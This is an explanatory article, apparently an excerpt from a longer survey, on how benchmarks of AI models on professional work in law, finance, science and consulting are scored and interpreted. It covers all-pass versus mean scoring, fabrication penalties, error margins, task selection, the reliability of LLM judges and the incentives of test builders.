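| ProfBench: physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | Professionals wrote them for the test | – | Request only (originally with documents) | LLM judge, partial credit | None | 61.3% (June 2026) |
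| GDPval: 44 occupations, some in finance | Experts' past work | 7 | All necessary files, web access | Experts compare two deliverables | A professional's deliverable | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1: banking, consulting, law | Simulated client projects | 2 | Office folders with irrelevant files, no web | LLM judge, all criteria | None | 84.2% Pass@1 (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
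| BankerToolBench: investment banking | Writers' past jobs at banks | 5 | Data room, market data, company filings | LLM judge, partial credit | None | 76.1% (MiniMax M3, June 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1: four business projects | Specialists wrote them for the test | – | Nearly 2,000 files, no web | LLM judges, rubric and comparisons between models | None | Elo 1811 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, December 2026) |
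| CritPt, original version: theoretical physics | Physicists' own research | – | Problem only | Program checks the final answer | None | 35.7% Pass@1 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierPhysics: physics research | Physicists' own projects | 140 | Instructions, data, literature | Automatic tests and LLM judge, all essential criteria | Authors' own papers, for 33 of 56 tasks | 27.4% Pass@1 (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |
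| FrontierChallenge: chemistry, materials, life science | Analyses of existing data | – | Goal, data, list of files to hand in | Automatic tests and LLM judge, 99.9 of 100 points | None | 20.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, August 2026) |

Only GDPval's graders compare a model's deliverable directly with a professional's, so most of the other scores can't show whether a model does better or worse than a professional.

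One set of tasks can produce several headline figures. On the public GDPval tasks, Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3%, while Artificial Analysis gives it an Elo rating of 1866. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* confirms that the 88.3% is a mean score from one LLM judge. The Elo rating is lower than the 1890 that the older Opus 4.8 had in June, but only because Artificial Analysis has since changed how it sets the scale. Mercor also lists its SUPERChem scores as plain Pass@1 on multiple-choice answers. GPT-6 Astra's 80.3% on those chemistry questions is therefore easier to compare with GPT-5's earlier 38.5% than it appears from Mercor's leaderboard.

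### One missed criterion

The same work can get very different scores depending on whether a test reports the average share of criteria met or the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its mean score is 85% however many criteria each task has. With four criteria per task, about the average in APEX-Agents, it meets all of them on 0.85⁴ = 52% of tasks. With 30, close to ProfBench's average, it meets all of them on 0.85³⁰ = 0.8% of tasks.

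Misses on real criteria evidently cluster, for example because a model that reads the wrong column of a table gets several facts wrong at once. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and if GPT-5.5 had missed them at random, its mean score of 76.8% would have come with an all-pass rate of about 3%. The actual rate was 25%. Neither metric can therefore be calculated from the other, and the two can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.8's mean score was slightly higher than GPT-5.5's, at 76.9%, but its all-pass rate was lower, at 23%.

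*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by all-pass because a mostly correct answer can still be useless. One question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company out of the first five. A model that overlooks the footnote can get most of the companies right and still give the user a wrong list.

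All-pass seems harsher in an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. The question is which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, are linked to a particular gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the main type and its features and met ten of the 11 criteria, but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate type. That mistake could matter in a medical reference work, but a doctor who only wanted to know the main type would have had a correct answer. On the same page, Gemini 4 Neon has the highest all-pass rate, at 33.4%. The best in September was 33.2%.

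*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) applies the same all-pass rule to 70 questions about spreadsheets. In one, a property professional wants a table of tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that can still be used. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed three that qualified only because the tenant could leave early. Those three were on another sheet, where a filter hid one of them. Zero is a reasonable mark, since someone forecasting rent from the list would have no reason to suspect that a third of the tenancies were missing. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest all-pass rate, 38.3%, and the median was 19.3%.

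### Harvey LAB-AA: no credit for inventions

All-pass scoring is especially demanding when the rubric is long. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent must search the company's contracts for clauses that take effect when ownership changes and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files. A memo could meet 50 of the criteria and still miss the clause that lets the company's largest customer leave.

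Artificial Analysis runs its own version of this test, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but passed 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks.

The current version, 1.1, also gives zero to any work containing a fabrication that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis uses one LLM judge to list statements that contradict the client's documents, credit them with things they don't contain, or have no basis in them. A second judge reviews each finding and dismisses the doubtful ones. The check doesn't cover court cases or statutes, so a made-up precedent wouldn't trigger it. Artificial Analysis added the rule after Harvey found that fabrications strongly influenced which of two otherwise thorough documents lawyers preferred.

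The scoring rule changes which model looks best. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any of the other 14 leading entries. But it also averaged the most material inventions, 1.68 per task, and its final score was 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8% of the criteria, averaged 0.06 inventions per task and scored 15.0%. A specialised version, Astra for Law 6.2, had the highest final score, 20.8%.

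### Repeated attempts and margins of error

A model with a Pass@1 of 70% can be reliable or erratic. If it solves the same 70 of 100 tasks every time, its Pass^4 is also 70%. If it has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its Pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Real models fall between these extremes, as GPT-5.2 did on APEX-Agents.

The number of tasks limits how precise a score can be. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 80 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/80), or 4.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about nine points either way. Halving the margin would take 320 tasks. Running each of the 80 tasks more often can't replace adding tasks, because repeated runs don't show how the model would do on different ones.

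Garre and colleagues use this formula for GDP.xlsx. Gemini 4 Argon's score of 38.3% has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so its margin could be as wide as 11 points. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%, which is within that margin. Both models did the same tasks, though, so a task-by-task comparison might still show a clear difference. The margins don't include errors from a wrong answer key or a strict judge.

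Testers also treat unfinished attempts differently. Garre and colleagues exclude attempts that run out of time on GDP.xlsx, while Artificial Analysis counts errors and missing attempts on GDP.pdf as zero. If 40 of 100 attempts pass, 40 fail and 20 time out, the score is 50% if timeouts are excluded and 40% if they count as zero.

### Conditions the tests share

In almost all these tests, the model receives one written request, can't ask questions and hands in one piece of work. A consultant would ask the client which market to include, but the model has to guess, and a wrong guess can make it fail the task. Unusually complete requests, like those in GDPval, partly make up for this. Epoch AI adds that the tasks leave out the policies and strategy of the wider business, and that the files may be simpler because the writers removed confidential data.

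Choosing tasks that models fail lowers scores. Garre and colleagues kept a question for GDP.pdf only if at least two frontier models made a serious mistake on it. Suppose models always answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and get each of the other 200 right 30% of the time. They would score 86% on the full set, but only about 30% once the filter removed the 800 easy questions. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that GDP.pdf pass rates don't measure performance on professional document work in general. Task writers for GDP.xlsx also started from work that models had got wrong, and ProfBench, APEX-Agents and FrontierScience favoured difficult tasks too.

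The harness can lower a model's score. Epoch AI suspected in February that this was happening on APEX-Agents, which gave agents 79 tools. Many of these only repackaged standard Python software that models could already use, and the agents had to manage the list themselves. Mercor now describes the harness as having "truncated tools", so it has probably shortened the list. Some of the rise in APEX-Agents scores since February may therefore come from a better harness. The physics-intern harness likewise raised scores on CritPt without any change to the models.

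### Epoch AI's comparison of three work tests

Epoch AI compared GDPval and APEX-Agents with the Remote Labor Index, a test by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The index has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as designing animations for earbuds. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours on each project on average, and clients paid about $600 per project. Raters decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

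In February 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, compared with 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work with a human's, so the 70-point gap comes mainly from the tasks and tools. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which are longer and mostly involve images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text. Agents also couldn't run programs such as Photoshop in the test's Linux environment. The testers later installed more software and extended the one-hour limit, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 4%.

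Epoch AI expects high scores on these tests to change professional jobs without fully automating them. Professionals would hand self-contained tasks to models and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. It may soon be possible to test this forecast, because the top scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents are now both near 85%, although a revision made APEX-Agents easier.

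On an Epoch AI podcast, two of the organization's researchers disagree about how much such scores show. Tom Adamczewski says that progress on GDPval hasn't fully shown up in productivity statistics, although OpenAI intended the test as an early sign of economic change. In 2020, Adamczewski would also have expected models that could answer half of GPQA to have far larger effects than they did. Greg Burnham replies that people expect too much of benchmarks. Burnham takes a high GDPval score to mean that a model can do self-contained tasks like those in the test, which fits Burnham's own experience of delegating written reports to models. Both views can be right if self-contained tasks make up only a small part of most jobs.

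### Do LLM judges agree with experts?

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measures how well two LLM judges and a group of crowd workers agree with experts' ratings of summaries. Its scale is like the kappa used for ProfBench, where negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The crowd workers scored 0.02 on coherence and −0.35 on consistency. Both LLM judges scored much higher on these two qualities, and one reached 0.65 on consistency, but both also scored below zero on fluency. An LLM judge can therefore be a better substitute for an expert than an untrained person is and still fail on a particular quality, even with summaries, which are simpler to judge than merger models.

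Judges have more trouble with standards that the rubric doesn't state. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges came closest to human raters when the rubric described something visible in the text, and fell short when the raters relied on shared conventions, such as marking a language learner's essay against other learners' essays. The study couldn't rule out other causes, including a reluctance to give top marks. Professional work has many such conventions, and a judge that doesn't know how a bank lays out a valuation can't tell whether a spreadsheet follows the bank's practice.

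*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using any human ratings made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not more with people. Agreement within a panel of LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) finds that rubrics written by language models mostly cover surface features such as format and length, and omit unstated requirements. ProfBench and BankerToolBench avoid this by paying professionals to write rubrics, which costs much more. *Xpertbench* (2026) also gives its LLM judge examples of experts' assessments to bring its marks closer to the experts' marks.

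Even a judge that agrees with experts can't correct for something the scoring rules leave out. The original Harvey LAB-AA, for example, had no penalty for made-up content. To find such gaps, testers have to ask professionals whether they would use the work, as BankerToolBench did.

### Who builds the tests

AI developers built several of the tests, including OpenAI's GDPval and FrontierScience and NVIDIA's ProfBench, and these companies benefit if their own models score well or if progress looks fast. Even so, a competitor's model ranked above OpenAI's own in OpenAI's first GDPval study. Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA scores with its own measurements and found no significant differences for the top models, but its measurements have standard errors of two to three points, so it could have missed exaggerations of less than about five points. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test,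 and a developer has more room to influence the result when it writes the rubric and chooses the judge.

Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI sell expert-written data or the services of experts to AI developers, so they gain when the best models fail a test. But tests also need hard tasks to distinguish between strong models. Harvey sells AI software to law firms and benefits if they adopt its definition of good legal work.

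Universities produced CritPt, PRBench-Physics and SUPERChem. Academics have less to sell, but a test attracts more attention when well-known models fail it. Academic tests can also contain faults, as the audit of CritPt showed. Surge AI keeps 67 of the 70 tasks in GDP.xlsx private, which makes such audits harder.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) predicted that models would probably saturate existing benchmarks by 2028, but that rare errors would keep them unsuitable for high-assurance work through at least 2029.

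Models plausibly do better on tasks whose answers a program can check, because developers can train them on such tasks automatically. Some results fit this explanation. In June, Claude Fable 5 did far better on the APEX-Agents consulting tasks, most of which have checkable answers, than on AA-Briefcase. On FrontierPhysics, many attempts with correct numbers still failed a criterion essential to scientific validity. In software, where a program can test every output, Adamczewski describes models rebuilding an existing program, a task that might take an engineer several weeks.

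Checkable tasks can still be hard. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 work tasks with checkable outcomes, and agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest group on average. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers in PRBench-Physics, where most of the score depends on matching published numbers. Models have also improved quickly on open-ended work, and the best GDPval result rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months.

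Scoring rules can also create an apparent gap. A model with a 98% chance of meeting each requirement passes 98% of tasks that have one checkable answer. If it must meet all of 55 independent criteria, the median number in Harvey LAB-AA, it passes only 0.98⁵⁵ = 33% of tasks. The pass rate falls because the open-ended tasks have more requirements, even though the model is equally good at each one. The results above are therefore better evidence of a gap in pass rates than of a growing gap in ability. To measure a growing gap in ability, researchers would have to follow both kinds of task over time, with similar numbers of requirements and the same scoring rule.
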